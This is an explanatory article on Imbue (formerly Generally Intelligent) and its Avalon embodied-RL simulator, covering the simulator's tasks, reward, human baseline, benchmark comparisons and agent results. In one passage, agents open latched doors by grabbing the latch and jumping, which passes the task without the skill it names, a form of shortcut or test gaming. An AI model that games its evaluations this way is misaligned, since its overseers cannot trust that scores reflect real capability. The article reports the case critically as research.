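# Avalon and the early embodied-agent research of Kanjun Qiu's company Generally Intelligent

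## Why Qiu and Albrecht began with agents in simulated worlds

Imbue, called Generally Intelligent until September 2023, is an artificial intelligence research company in San Francisco. Kanjun Qiu, its chief executive, and Josh Albrecht, its chief technology officer, founded it to build AI systems with general, human-like abilities. Its early research focused on agents, programs that observe their surroundings and choose actions, which it trained in simulated three-dimensional worlds. The main public result was Avalon, an open-source simulator and benchmark (a fixed set of tests for comparing systems). The company released Avalon in October 2022 and presented it that year at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. In 2023 the company turned from this work to agents that reason in language.

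Generally Intelligent was Qiu and Albrecht's third company together. Albrecht had recruited Qiu from Dropbox to join Ember, which built a virtual-reality headset. Their next company, Sourceress, used machine learning to find job candidates. In a 2023 Latent Space interview, *Why AI Agents Don't Work (yet)*, Qiu said that the product worked but that customers stopped paying once they had filled their vacancies. The pair had considered starting an AI laboratory after Ember, when several of their housemates were joining OpenAI, but chose recruiting as the more practical course.

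### Learning without labels

The company's early work used reinforcement learning (RL), in which an agent learns by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation, takes an action and gets a numerical reward. Training then adjusts the agent's neural network so that actions that led to more reward over time become more likely. Someone has to supply the reward, though not the right answers, and where rewards are rare the agent may act for a long time before it has anything to learn from.

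In self-supervised learning, a network learns from unlabelled data, without rewards, by predicting or comparing parts of the data itself. For example, it might predict the left half of a picture from the right half, or the next word of a text from the words before it.

An embodied agent senses and acts through a body, which in Avalon is a simulated head and two hands. Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist who created the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, argued in Quanta Magazine's *By Exploring Virtual Worlds, AI Learns in New Ways* (2022) that interacting with an environment and changing it matters more than the body itself.

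RL systems were weak at generalization, which means performing well in worlds or tasks not met in training. Albrecht, Fetterman and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Avalon* that RL systems had matched or beaten people at Go and Atari games but typically failed in unfamiliar environments, even ones from the same distribution as the training environments.

The founders' thinking started with self-supervised learning. The company's LinkedIn page gives 2021 as the founding year, but Qiu told Latent Space that serious planning began in late 2019 and early 2020. Two self-supervised methods for images, MoCo and SimCLR, had just appeared. Both train a network to give similar outputs for two altered copies of one photograph and dissimilar outputs for different photographs. Language models were already learning from raw text through self-supervision. Qiu reasoned that if one approach worked on both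 images and text, perhaps machines could learn as people do, since people aren't given the answers either. The founders found early versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model, not very useful, but they saw many ways to improve it.

Albrecht gave much the same account in The Cognitive Revolution's *Imbue CTO Josh Albrecht on Creating AI Agents*. He wanted to get away from supervised systems, which needed huge teams of people to label data.

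Success on photographs showed that a network can learn without labels, but left open whether it learns anything like a child does, because people had still chosen the photographs. In an interview summarized in Imbue's *A new AI research lab* (2021), Albrecht pointed out that image collections contain no blank walls because nobody photographs them, whereas most of what a person sees is just as boring.

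### The BYOL analysis

By August 2020 the team was publishing. Abe Fetterman, a plasma physicist by training, and Albrecht took apart a method that Jean-Bastien Grill and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had introduced that year in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*, or BYOL for short. BYOL uses two networks. Each sees a different altered copy of the same image, and the "online" network learns to predict the output of the "target" network. The target's weights follow a slow-moving average of the online network's weights. If p is the prediction and z′ the target's output, training minimizes

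−(p · z′) / (‖p‖ ‖z′‖),

which reaches its lowest value, −1, when the two point in the same direction.

Both networks can make the prediction perfect without learning anything by giving the same output for every image. SimCLR and MoCo prevent this collapse by pushing the outputs for different images apart. BYOL's loss has no term that does this, which raises the question of why it works.

Fetterman and Albrecht found a clue by accident, as they described in Imbue's *Understanding self-supervised and contrastive learning with "Bootstrap Your Own Latent" (BYOL)* (2020). Their first version of BYOL did no better than chance because they had left out batch normalization, a step that rescales a layer's outputs using their mean and spread across the batch of images being processed together. They then trained variants for ten epochs (passes through the data) and measured how well a simple classifier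 could sort images using each network's outputs. Accuracy was 57.7 percent with batch normalization and 28.3 percent without it, compared with 28.8 percent for a random network. Without batch normalization, the outputs for different images had become almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9999, compared with 0.27 in the working version. They argued that batch normalization indirectly introduces contrast between images, because it compares each image with the average of its batch.

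DeepMind answered within about two months. In *BYOL works even without batch statistics*, Richemond, Grill and colleagues (2020) confirmed that BYOL in its usual configuration performed at chance when all batch normalization was removed. But when they replaced it with group normalization and weight standardization, neither of which uses information from other images in the batch, BYOL reached 73.9 percent accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 74.3 percent for the original. BYOL therefore does not need to compare images within a batch. They proposed that batch normalization mainly makes up for badly scaled starting weights. With better starting weights and no normalization during training, BYOL still reached 65.7 percent.

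The observation held up, but the explanation did not. Imbue had reported that BYOL could learn something without batch normalization if it used a different optimizer or a penalty on large weights, but had treated these as fragile substitutes for the same effect. The work was careful and useful. It also shows how hard it is to explain why even one small component of a neural network works, which matters for a company that would soon base its safety case on understanding.

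### The argument for simulated worlds

In early 2021 Albrecht still ranked self-supervised learning well above RL. According to Imbue, Albrecht liked AI researcher Yann LeCun's comparison of unsupervised learning to a cake and RL to only the cherry on top. The team already planned to use simulated environments, mostly as experimental tools, since a researcher can adjust the level of detail and see at what point a method breaks. The team wanted to know whether a network could learn that a hidden object still exists, or how gravity works.

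A gap in self-supervised learning raised RL's standing. Albrecht told The Cognitive Revolution that a self-supervised system can learn all sorts of patterns, but it isn't clear which ones it should learn. An agent could spend its whole life studying the pattern on a wall. If it has to find food and stay alive, it has a reason to attend to some things and ignore others, and RL supplies that reason as a reward.

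The company set out the full argument in October 2022, in Imbue's *Introducing Generally Intelligent*. The argument starts from a common definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. On that definition, the way to build a general agent is to give it many different tasks and add harder ones as it improves. The definition does not specify the tasks or their order.

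The founders held that human cognitive abilities evolved in response to problems of survival, so an artificial world should pose problems of that type. Albrecht held a strong version of this view. Other primates have brains almost identical to ours but little language, and Albrecht concluded that intelligence is "99% there in the monkey brain", in a remark quoted by Imbue. The company therefore started with climbing, jumping and throwing. Tasks that match the stages of a child's mental development would follow, and in late 2022 the company was exploring two of them: following instructions in language, and learning within a single lifetime.

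Many others shared the founders' view. At an event covered by MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum traced the idea of a machine that starts like a baby and learns like a child back to Alan Turing. Viviane Clay, an embodied-AI researcher, told Quanta Magazine in June 2022 that every proven case of intelligence had learned by interacting with the world. That is true of animals, but it doesn't settle whether machines must learn the same way. The experimental support was modest. One group improved object detection by nearly 12 percent by letting an agent interact with its surroundings, but embodied agents were still far from mastering any task that involved handling objects.

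The weakest premise in 2022 was that physical skill comes first and language later. GPT-3, which had been public for two years, could translate, answer questions and write short programs without ever having climbed or thrown anything. If 99 percent of intelligence lies in the monkey brain, language models appeared to have acquired much of the remaining 1 percent without the rest. Qiu and Albrecht knew these models well, and Tom Brown, the GPT-3 paper's lead author, was one of their investors.

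Qiu and Albrecht thought the models of the day lacked something basic. In Imbue's launch post, the founders wrote that these models struggled to learn from others, to extrapolate safely, and to learn continuously from small amounts of data. Albrecht later gave The Cognitive Revolution an example of poor extrapolation. He said that if the names of two common commands in the programming language Python are swapped, a language model fails at the next task, while a person would find the swap odd and carry on.

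These complaints were fair in 2022, and the last of them still has prominent backers. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of RL, has co-founded a laboratory to build agents that never stop learning from their own experience, and in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* he says language models are roughly a quarter of intelligence. But a flaw in text-trained models is not evidence that training agents in a survival game will fix it. RL was, if anything, worse at learning from little data. RL algorithms usually need millions of attempts to learn anything meaningful, as the researcher Roozbeh Mottaghi told Quanta Magazine, and Albrecht also called RL much less efficient than most other learning.

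### The safety case

The founders gave safety as a reason for this approach. In Imbue's launch post, they argued that engineers find it hard to make safe bridges or chemical processes without the underlying theory, and that the same should hold for capable AI. The company therefore planned to train many different agent designs and learn what each component does. Albrecht had also said in 2021 that things are more likely to go well if the intelligences we build resemble us and we understand them.

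The bridge comparison supports the argument less than it seems to. Masons built sound stone bridges for centuries before anyone had a theory of structures, using trial and error and generous safety margins, and some of their bridges fell down. The comparison works only if failures of advanced AI would be too harmful to learn from in that way. Many people in AI safety believe this, but it is a separate claim that needs its own defence.

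On the day of the launch, Generally Intelligent made a further argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where people discuss how to do the most good. Academic laboratories have far less computing power than companies. A fast, free simulator would let them study how agents generalize and where they fail, in a setting "not intended to transfer capabilities to the real world". Academics could then do basic science without advancing what the most powerful systems can do.

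This depends on skills learned in the game not carrying over to the real world, and there was already evidence that they sometimes do. In 2018 OpenAI trained a robotic hand in simulation to manipulate a real cube. Drones later learned in simulation to avoid collisions, and a four-legged robot completed an hour-long hike in the Swiss Alps in the time a person takes. Quanta Magazine described these successes four months before Avalon's release. Albrecht was "very excited" in 2021 about moving skills from simulation to reality, according to notes that Imbue published.

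An agent trained in Avalon could not simply be transferred to a robot, because Avalon's objects were oversized and its images coarse. But training methods transfer much more easily than trained agents. A technique that makes agents generalize better in Avalon might well do so elsewhere, and the company hoped to find such techniques because its declared aim was to deploy human-level systems across a wide range of economically useful tasks. The safety case therefore depended on Avalon's lessons about safety carrying over to real agents while its lessons about capability did not, and it is hard to see why only the former would. When the world being simulated is itself software, even the gap between training and use has shrunk. *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* (Stanciuc, 2026) described a start-up that builds simulated workplaces to train agents for real jobs.

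### The money behind the bet

None of this work was likely to bring in revenue soon. The founders had considered moving into AI research since Sourceress's first funding round, but had held back partly because they were unsure how it could be a business. By 2021 Albrecht's answer was that the returns to more general AI would be large enough for venture investors to wait. Imbue's notes give Albrecht's forecast as a 60 to 70 percent chance of artificial general intelligence within 10 to 20 years. Albrecht defined this as the point at which 90 percent of economically valuable human tasks could be done with less than a million dollars of engineering. Starting with animal skills and working upwards was a defensible plan on that timescale.

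Imbue announced that investors had contributed over $20 million by October 2022 and committed more than $100 million in future funding, and that they understood the project had no medium-term commercial milestones. The larger sum was a combination of options and technical milestones, so the company did not yet have it. Besides Brown, the backers included Jed McCaleb, founder of the Astera Institute; Jonas Schneider, who had led robotics at OpenAI; and Drew Houston, the chief executive of Dropbox. On the page for the company's podcast, *Generally Intelligent*, Qiu described the funding as enough for a decade of research.

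With that backing, the company could build a simulator from scratch and give it away, even though text-trained models were then a much faster way to get paying customers. The announced terms didn't restrict the money to work on game worlds, so the founders were also free to change direction.

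## How the Avalon simulator and its tasks work

Generally Intelligent built its own simulator because existing benchmarks did not test the abilities it cared about. Qiu told Latent Space that other RL researchers saw this as the field's biggest obstacle. They had few ways to study planning or curiosity in settings where those abilities helped an agent do better. Albrecht told The Cognitive Revolution that most Atari games just penalize an agent for exploring. Researchers also tended to handcraft a reward for each task, and Qiu wanted agents that could handle many kinds of task without handcrafted rewards.

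Researchers outside the company had similar complaints. Nicklas Hansen, who studies generalization in RL, described one workaround in a podcast episode from Imbue (2022). Hansen's group changed how an existing benchmark's simulation looked, which gave them only limited variety.

### One episode from the agent's side

Each episode takes place in a newly generated world, usually an island, where the agent must find and eat the food while staying alive. Avalon is named after the land in Arthurian legend, and Albrecht and colleagues give the name's original meaning as "the isle of fruit trees".

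The agent receives an observation and chooses an action ten times per simulated second. Each observation includes a 96 by 96 pixel image that shows the agent's point of view, including its own hands, with a colour and a distance for each pixel. The observation also includes numbers for how the agent's head, hands and body have just moved, where its head and hands are, and whether each hand is touching or holding something. Other numbers give its energy and the time remaining. The simulator stores the exact position of every object, but the designers withheld this from the agent because human players would not have it either.

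An action has 21 components, modelled on a virtual-reality (VR) headset and two hand controllers. Eighteen move and turn the head and both hands, each along three directions and around three axes. Two make the hands grip, and one makes the agent jump. The agent has no command for climbing or eating. To climb a cliff, it has to reach up with one hand, grip the rock, pull down, and then do the same with the other hand without letting go. To eat an apple, it has to pick the apple up and bring it within half a metre of its head. A simpler set of nine components, for mouse and keyboard, includes an eat command, but the company used the full set in all the experiments it published.

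The agent starts with an energy level of 1. Most foods add 1, and a banana adds 0.5. Falls of less than 12 metres do no harm, while falls of more than 28 metres are fatal. A wolf's bite reduces energy by 0.5, and a snake's bite kills. The 17 kinds of animal follow different rules, which an agent can learn to exploit. For example, an eagle attacks only when the agent isn't looking at it, a jaguar gives up if the agent stands still, and a bear is too big to fit through a door. The episode ends when the agent's energy reaches zero, when it has eaten all the food, or when time runs out.

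### Twenty tasks that differ only in their worlds

Avalon has 20 tasks, which differ only in the world the agent is placed in. The reward, the physics and the available actions are the same in all of them, so whatever an agent learns about gripping a ledge applies in every task. Atari games each have their own rules and scoring, and researchers had found that training on several of them could make an agent worse at some. Avalon's shared reward also means that researchers don't have to handcraft one for each skill, which often requires hidden information about the state of the simulation.

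For each task, a program called a world generator builds worlds in which reaching the food requires a particular skill. It makes rugged terrain by repeatedly subdividing a surface and adding random noise, surrounds the land with water, and adds plants suited to each area. It then puts an obstacle between the agent and the food. In the "jump" task, the obstacle is a chasm that the agent can jump across only at a certain point. In "climb", it is a cliff that the agent can climb only along a certain path. In "bridge", the agent has to lay a log across a gap, and in "open", the food is behind a door.

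Each of the 16 basic tasks tests one skill. Six are about getting around (move, explore, jump, climb, descend and scramble), four involve animals (hunt, throw, avoid and fight), and six involve handling food or objects (eat, open, carry, push, stack and bridge). Each generator takes a difficulty value between 0 and 1 and uses it to set the details of the task. In the jump task, the chasm gets wider and the place to cross gets narrower as difficulty rises. In the open task, the agent can simply walk through the easiest doors, while the hardest have up to three locks, including a timed switch. In the eat task, the easiest worlds have an apple within reach. Harder ones might have a coconut, which the agent has to drop from a height, or an avocado, which it has to hit with a rock. The company's training method raised the difficulty as agents improved.

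The four compositional tasks combine these skills. Most obstacles are rings of altered terrain around the agent or the food, so a generator can put one ring inside another. If a chasm surrounds a cliff with food on top, the agent has to jump and then climb. In the navigate task, the agent can see the food from the start but has to get past up to four obstacles. In the find task, the food may be out of sight, and the gather task has several pieces of food. The survive task adds predators and prey, and can include elements of every other task.

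The generators do not always produce worlds that require the intended skill. In some fight worlds, for instance, the agent can reach the food without defeating the predator. Albrecht and colleagues hoped that worlds with several solutions would help agents transfer skills between tasks. However, an agent that scores well on the fight task has eaten the food but may not be able to fight.

The tasks also fill only part of the gap Qiu described. In 16 of the 20, the agent can see the food or prey from its starting point if it turns around, so searching matters mainly in explore, find, gather and survive. Getting past four obstacles in a row takes some planning, but not much compared with most things people plan.

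### Three kinds of generalization

This design lets researchers test generalization in several ways. The easiest test puts an agent in new worlds from a familiar task, so an agent trained on jump faces chasms it has never seen. A harder test uses a different task with similar demands, such as scramble, which mixes walking, jumping and climbing over rough ground. Researchers can also train an agent on the 16 basic tasks and test it on the compositional ones, where it has to combine skills it has only used separately.

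Researchers can change one feature at a time, such as the width of a gap or the number of predators, and see when an agent starts to fail. The simulator has 34 settings for terrain shape, 43 for vegetation areas, and many others for buildings, lighting and animals.

The standard benchmark uses little of this variety. Albrecht and colleagues mainly varied the height and layout of the land. They kept the colours and models of trees, food and animals fixed, as well as the size and weight of objects, and made apples the only fruit in most tasks. They planned to add variety as agents improved. Their description of Avalon as far more varied than earlier benchmarks applies more to what the simulator can produce than to the worlds in which they tested their agents.

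### Reward and score

During training, the agent's reward at each step is

R = E_food − E_fall − E_predators − P_move − P_frame.

The first three terms are the energy the agent gains from food and loses to falls and predators. The other two are penalties that reduce the reward but not the agent's energy. P_frame is 0.0001 per step and encourages the agent to hurry. P_move penalizes effort and is meant to discourage erratic movement. With the published settings, the penalty for climbing one metre is about 0.000006, less than a tenth of the penalty for a single step.

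This is a sparse reward, since only eating makes it positive. Until an agent first manages to eat, it gets nothing but penalties.

For testing, the company used a simpler formula:

S = max(0, E_final − E_start + 0.0001 × T),

where T is the number of steps left before the time limit. Suppose an agent starts an avoid episode with an energy of 1. A wolf bites it once, which costs 0.5, and it then eats an apple, which adds 1. Its final energy is 1.5. If 2,000 steps remain, its score is 1.5 − 1 + 0.2 = 0.7.

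The formula weights food and injuries much more heavily than speed. Avoid has a limit of five minutes, or 3,000 steps, so its time bonus is at most 0.3. One wolf bite lowers the score as much as 500 seconds of delay. An agent that eats nothing always scores zero, because it either runs out of time and gets no bonus or dies and loses 1 point, which is more than the bonus can make up. Even in the longest tasks, which last 15 minutes, the bonus is at most 0.9.

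Raw scores from different tasks are hard to compare, so the company rescaled them to give a human-normalized score:

(agent's score − random agent's score) / (average human score − random agent's score).

If people average 1.25 on this task and a random agent averages 0, the agent in the example scores 0.7 / 1.25 = 0.56, or 56 percent of human performance. Albrecht and colleagues also recommended the optimality gap, the average amount by which an agent falls short of human level. It gives no extra credit for runs above that level, so a few very fast successes cannot offset many failures.

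### The human baseline

The human scores came from 32 volunteers, who ranged from complete beginners to people with extensive experience with similar games. They played in VR, and the software converted their movements into the same 21 components that the agents used. The company recorded about 215 hours of play on 1,000 evaluation worlds, 50 for each task. At least five people played each world. Of the 6,145 episodes, 5,183 (84 percent) ended with a score above zero.

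The team replaced ten of the original worlds, four because of bugs and six because nobody could finish them. On inspection, only one of those six was impossible, and the other five were very hard.

The human baseline is unusually thorough for an RL benchmark, but it has weaknesses. Players could restart a world if they failed or got stuck, and the company did not count those attempts toward the five playthroughs it needed, which may have raised the human average. Two people played nearly all the worlds, so they account for close to a third of the episodes. Players also had written instructions and at least two practice worlds for each task, and they already knew what apples and doors were. The agents had to learn all of this from pixels and rewards.

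### How Avalon compared with other benchmarks

Procedural generation was already common in RL. OpenAI's Procgen, which Cobbe and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, has 16 video games with levels generated by an algorithm. In a typical test, such as the one in *Understanding and Improving Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an agent trains on 200 levels of a game and then plays new ones. *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Modulating Masks* (2022) points out that each game has its own reward. This makes Procgen less suited to studying how skills carry over between tasks.

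MineRL gives agents tasks in the video game Minecraft. Its worlds are large and varied, but its reward is handcrafted in the way Qiu wanted to avoid. According to *JueWu-MC* (2021), which describes an agent for the MineRL competition, a log earns 1 point, an iron ingot 128 and a diamond 1,024.

DeepMind's XLand, described in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), came closer to Avalon. It generated 3D worlds and multiplayer games and used a single reward function, but it gave agents an explicit description of their goal, and DeepMind had not released it to the public. *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter, a survival game that tests many abilities in one environment and measures progress by achievements such as finding resources and making tools. Habitat simulates realistic indoor scenes very quickly, but its agents can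 do little to the objects around them.

| Benchmark | Worlds | Actions | Public in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avalon | Generated 3D islands and buildings | 21 components, mostly continuous | Yes |
| Procgen | 16 2D games with generated levels | 15 discrete actions | Yes |
| MineRL | Minecraft's generated 3D worlds | Continuous camera, discrete movement and crafting | Yes |
| XLand | Generated 3D worlds with multiplayer games | Small discrete set | No |
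| Crafter | Generated 2D world | Discrete | Yes |
| Habitat | Realistic 3D scenes, no procedural generation | Limited set, little physical interaction | Yes |

Avalon keeps reward, physics and actions the same across its tasks. In their abstract, Albrecht and colleagues call it unique for this, which is an overstatement because their own survey of earlier work credits both XLand and Crafter with a single reward function. Elsewhere in the paper, they make the narrower and more convincing claim that no other benchmark combined a shared reward with generated 3D worlds, learning from images, continuous actions and high speed.

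### Speed and the choice of Godot

Speed matters because RL agents need a lot of practice. Albrecht and colleagues measured about 7,000 steps per second for Avalon on one graphics processor (GPU), compared with fewer than 50 for MineRL and about 8,000 for Habitat. The company's standard training run of 50 million steps takes about two hours to simulate at 7,000 steps per second and more than 11 days at 50. Other researchers also found Minecraft too slow for RL and built a replacement that runs about 100 times as fast, described in *AssistanceZero* (2025).

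The project page by Albrecht and colleagues advertises speeds of up to 10,000 steps per second, which Avalon reached only in smaller worlds with a simpler renderer. With the renderer that the company used for its agents and basic graphics settings, Avalon ran at 6,853 steps per second on an older GPU in a small world, but at only 1,757 in a world 440 metres across.

These tests also left out the neural network, which takes up most of the time in real training, so making the simulator even faster would have helped little. Albrecht and colleagues say a training run took about 30 hours, but not how many steps it included. If they meant the standard 50 million, the whole system handled about 460 steps per second. That would still be roughly nine times MineRL's top speed, but far short of a hundredfold gain in practice.

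The company built Avalon on Godot, a free, open-source game engine (software that handles a game's graphics, physics and controls). Many popular RL environments run on top of existing games, which normally draw their images on a screen, but training usually happens on servers without one. MineRL, for example, runs two to three times slower without a display because the main processor draws the images instead of the GPU, according to documentation that *Dungeons and Data* (2022) cites. Because Godot is open source, the company could modify it to draw images on the GPU without a display.

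Godot also suited the academic laboratories the company hoped to reach. The engine is only about 30 megabytes, and Avalon adds a few thousand lines of code in Python and Godot's similar scripting language. Researchers can build new worlds in a visual editor and connect their agents through Gym, the standard interface for RL environments. The simulator is deterministic, so the same seed and actions always produce the same result. If an agent does something strange, a researcher can replay the episode and check the exact position of every object at each step.

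## What trained agents achieved in Avalon and how the work was received

To test existing methods on Avalon, Albrecht and colleagues trained agents with three standard RL algorithms. PPO updates the agent's network after each batch of experience and limits how much each update can change the agent's behaviour. IMPALA runs many copies of the agent at once and sends their experience to a central learner, which corrects for the copies being slightly out of date. DreamerV2 learns a model that predicts what will happen next and trains the agent on experience simulated by that model. None of the three used a pretrained language model.

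### The difficulty curriculum

The agents learned nothing when the company drew training worlds at random from the full range of difficulty. An untrained agent that moves its hands randomly may bring a nearby apple to its head by chance, but it will never stack a pyramid of stones that way.

The company trained agents with a difficulty curriculum, which makes worlds harder after successes and easier after failures. Each worker (a process that generates worlds) keeps a difficulty ceiling for every task, starting at 0, and picks each world's difficulty at random between 0 and the ceiling. If the agent eats all the food before time runs out, the worker raises the ceiling for that task by a fixed step. If the agent fails, the worker lowers it by the same step. The ceiling therefore tends to settle where the agent succeeds about half the time, and easy worlds still appear throughout training.

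For IMPALA the step was 0.005, so a worker needed at least 200 more successes than failures on a task to reach full difficulty. PPO's step was only 0.0003, which raised that number to more than 3,300. A standard run of 50 million environment steps leaves about 3.1 million for each of the 16 basic tasks if they get equal shares. With ten workers, PPO could have reached full difficulty on every task only by succeeding every time, in less than ten seconds per world. PPO agents therefore probably trained on few of the hardest worlds, which may have lowered their scores. But the company treated the step as a setting to tune, and a larger one may have worked worse.

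Without the curriculum, IMPALA scored 0.001 on eat and zero on every other task. These scores are less surprising given how rarely easy worlds come up. If all tasks are equally common, only one world in 160 is an eat world from the easiest tenth of the difficulty range.

The curriculum did not help with the throw task, on which every agent scored zero. Even in the easiest throw worlds, an agent gets no reward until it has picked up a rock, killed an animal with it and eaten the animal. The curriculum can only choose among the worlds the generator makes, and none of the throw worlds was easy enough.

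### The main results

In the main experiment, agents trained on the 16 basic tasks and were tested on all 20. The table gives human-normalized scores, where 1 is the human average. The first three columns average five runs of 50 million steps, and the last averages three longer runs.

| Tasks | PPO | DreamerV2 | IMPALA | IMPALA, 500 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 0.165 | 0.199 | 0.203 | 0.228 |
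| 16 basic | 0.202 | 0.244 | 0.247 | 0.274 |
| 4 compositional | 0.017 | 0.016 | 0.027 | 0.042 |
| Eat | 0.708 | 0.664 | 0.716 | 0.731 |
| Avoid | 0.493 | 0.515 | 0.603 | 0.582 |
| Scramble | 0.306 | 0.422 | 0.467 | 0.576 |
| Climb | 0.193 | 0.227 | 0.229 | 0.332 |
| Open | 0.055 | 0.126 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Hunt | 0.043 | 0.063 | 0.071 | 0.129 |
| Throw | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Navigate | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.012 | 0.040 |

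At ten steps per second, 50 million steps is about 58 days of continuous play. The human volunteers had about three hours to set up their headsets and practise, though they had been walking and picking things up all their lives.

IMPALA's score of 0.247 on the basic tasks means that it ate the food in roughly a quarter of the worlds. Most worlds have one piece of food, and an agent scores close to 1 if it eats that piece and 0 if it doesn't.

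The successes were mostly in easier worlds. For most tasks, ten of the 50 test worlds are at full difficulty, and the other 40 are spread evenly across the range. A score of 0.1 on open, stack or bridge therefore means the agent succeeded in about five worlds. The easiest worlds hardly test the skill, since some have doors the agent can walk through, stones already in place, or a log already across the gap. Albrecht and colleagues also attributed the agents' success on open and avoid mainly to forgiving easy levels.

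Agents could succeed at a task without using the skill it was named for. A person opens one of Avalon's latched doors by lifting the latch with a hand, but some agents learned to grab the latch and jump, pulling it up with them. This makes sense because jumping takes a single on-off command, while lifting a hand takes several well-judged movements. The trick opened doors reliably, but Albrecht and colleagues cautioned that the agents did not necessarily understand doors.

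A researcher could find out what such an agent had learned by testing it on doors where the trick fails, such as doors with a bolt that slides sideways. Avalon is well suited to such tests, but the company published none for this case. Scores on the other tasks, whether high or low, also need to be interpreted with caution.

The very low compositional scores don't show that the agents were unable to combine skills. An agent that gets past one obstacle a quarter of the time would get past two in a row about one time in 16, and four about one time in 256, even if it combined its skills perfectly. Navigate has up to four obstacles, so agents this unreliable would do badly on it anyway. Most of the agents' compositional successes were in survive, where food is often plentiful. Agents would have to become much better at the basic skills before these tasks could test how well they combine them.

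Ten times more training raised IMPALA's overall score only slightly, from 0.203 ± 0.013 to 0.228 ± 0.015, and the two ranges overlap. Albrecht and colleagues took this as a sign that IMPALA had nearly stopped improving, but noted that some tasks might still benefit from longer training. Scores rose noticeably on climb, scramble and hunt, and fell slightly on jump, push and avoid.

### Transfer between tasks

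The most encouraging results concerned transfer, where practice on one task improves performance on another. Albrecht and colleagues trained separate IMPALA agents on one basic task each and compared them with the agents trained on all 16. Every agent had 50 million steps in total, so each single-task agent had about 16 times as much practice on its task as the agents trained on all 16.

| Task | Trained alone | Trained on all 16 basic tasks |
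|---|---|---|
| Avoid | 0.000 | 0.603 |
| Fight | 0.000 | 0.235 |
| Climb | 0.000 | 0.229 |
| Descend | 0.000 | 0.173 |
| Jump | 0.112 | 0.309 |
| Eat | 0.751 | 0.716 |
| Scramble | 0.630 | 0.467 |
| Hunt | 0.250 | 0.071 |

On eight tasks, including push, stack, carry and bridge, the specialists scored zero and the jointly trained agents did not. Averaged over the 16 basic tasks, the specialists' scores come to 0.154, compared with 0.247 for joint training. (Albrecht and colleagues wrote that jump was also too hard to learn alone, but their own results give the specialist 0.112.)

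Sparse reward probably explains much of this. An agent that trains only on climb gets no reward until it happens to climb a cliff, pick up an apple and bring it to its head. In joint training, it learns to walk to food and eat it in the easier eat and move worlds, so only the climbing is left to discover. The agent may also reuse movements across tasks, such as gripping rock, which it could learn in scramble and use in climb. The published experiments don't separate these two explanations. Training an agent on only eat, move and climb would have helped to do so.

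Joint training also lowered some scores. Albrecht and colleagues attributed the slightly lower joint score on eat to less practice, which could also explain the lower score on scramble. In the longer joint runs, with about 31 million steps per task, the scramble score rose to 0.576, close to the specialist's 0.630. The hunt score reached only 0.129, about half of what its specialist achieved with 50 million steps. Learning the other tasks seems to have interfered with hunting. In most of them the food stays still, which may have taught the agents habits that don't work on a fleeing rabbit.

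The company also varied which tasks the agents trained on. IMPALA agents trained on all 20 tasks scored 0.153 overall, compared with 0.203 for those trained only on the 16 basic tasks and 0.017 for those trained only on the four compositional tasks. The agents trained only on basic tasks did best even on the compositional tasks, scoring 0.027, compared with 0.016 for those trained on all 20 and 0.002 for those trained only on the compositional tasks. The margins of error on the first two of these scores just touch, so it is safer to conclude that adding compositional worlds to the training did not help. Albrecht and colleagues suspected that those worlds were still too hard to teach the agents much. If so, the agents mostly wasted their time in them, and the result is better evidence about how to use a limited amount of training than about how well agents combine skills.

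### How much the baselines show

These scores are baselines for other researchers to beat, and they are weak evidence about what RL could achieve in Avalon. Albrecht and colleagues said they had time for only a few algorithms, and a run took only about 30 hours. They searched for good settings automatically, but on shorter runs. They also ran DreamerV2 without its discrete latent variables, one of its main differences from the first version of Dreamer.

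Sparse reward was the agents' main difficulty, but the company published no scores for methods aimed at it. The code that Albrecht and colleagues released did include one such method, BYOL-Explore, which gives the agent extra reward for reaching situations that it predicts badly. BYOL-Explore builds on BYOL, which Fetterman and Albrecht had analysed in 2020. None of the baselines learned from the company's recordings of human play.

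Eight months after Avalon's release, the company published evidence of how much training settings can matter. *Tune As You Scale* (Fetterman, Kitanidis et al., 2023) introduced CARBS, an algorithm that searches for good hyperparameters, the settings researchers choose before training, such as the learning rate. CARBS tracks the best settings it has found for each amount of training compute and considers small variations on them. It then uses a statistical model of past runs to pick the variation with the largest expected improvement for the compute it requires.

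Fetterman and colleagues tried CARBS on plain PPO in Procgen's 16 games. With the settings that Procgen's creators had tuned, PPO reached 0.79 of the maximum possible score after about 12 hours of training per game. They then tuned 13 hyperparameters separately for each game, using eight parallel workers for nine days. This raised PPO's score after the same 12 hours to 0.92. Tuned PPO could also match the original 0.79 in a quarter of the time. They said that this effectively solved the benchmark and that, to their knowledge, it beat every other published result.

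If tuning can do this for a baseline that its creators had already tuned, poor tuning may partly explain a low score in Avalon. PPO's last place among the three algorithms is especially doubtful. After about a year of further experiments, Albrecht and colleagues reported on Avalon's project page that well-tuned PPO could do reasonably well on the more basic tasks, though they gave no numbers.

The Procgen results are only a partial guide to Avalon, however. PPO was already earning plenty of reward on Procgen, so CARBS had something to improve, but better settings help much less when an agent almost never reaches the food. CARBS also tuned PPO separately for each Procgen game, whereas in Avalon one agent must handle every task. According to the same project page, most RL algorithms still struggled with the compositional tasks after all that work. The basic scores from 2022 are therefore best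 read as a starting point that tuning could raise, while the compositional scores probably reflect a harder problem.

### Reception and later use

The Avalon paper appeared in the NeurIPS 2022 datasets and benchmarks track. Zavrel (2022), in *A Guide to NeurIPS 2022*, counted 163 papers in that track and 2,672 in the main conference. On its project page, the company calls Avalon a "NeurIPS Spotlight Paper", a label conferences give to a selected share of accepted papers. The conference lists the paper, by Albrecht and colleagues, as a poster. Spotlight papers often have posters too, so both may be right.

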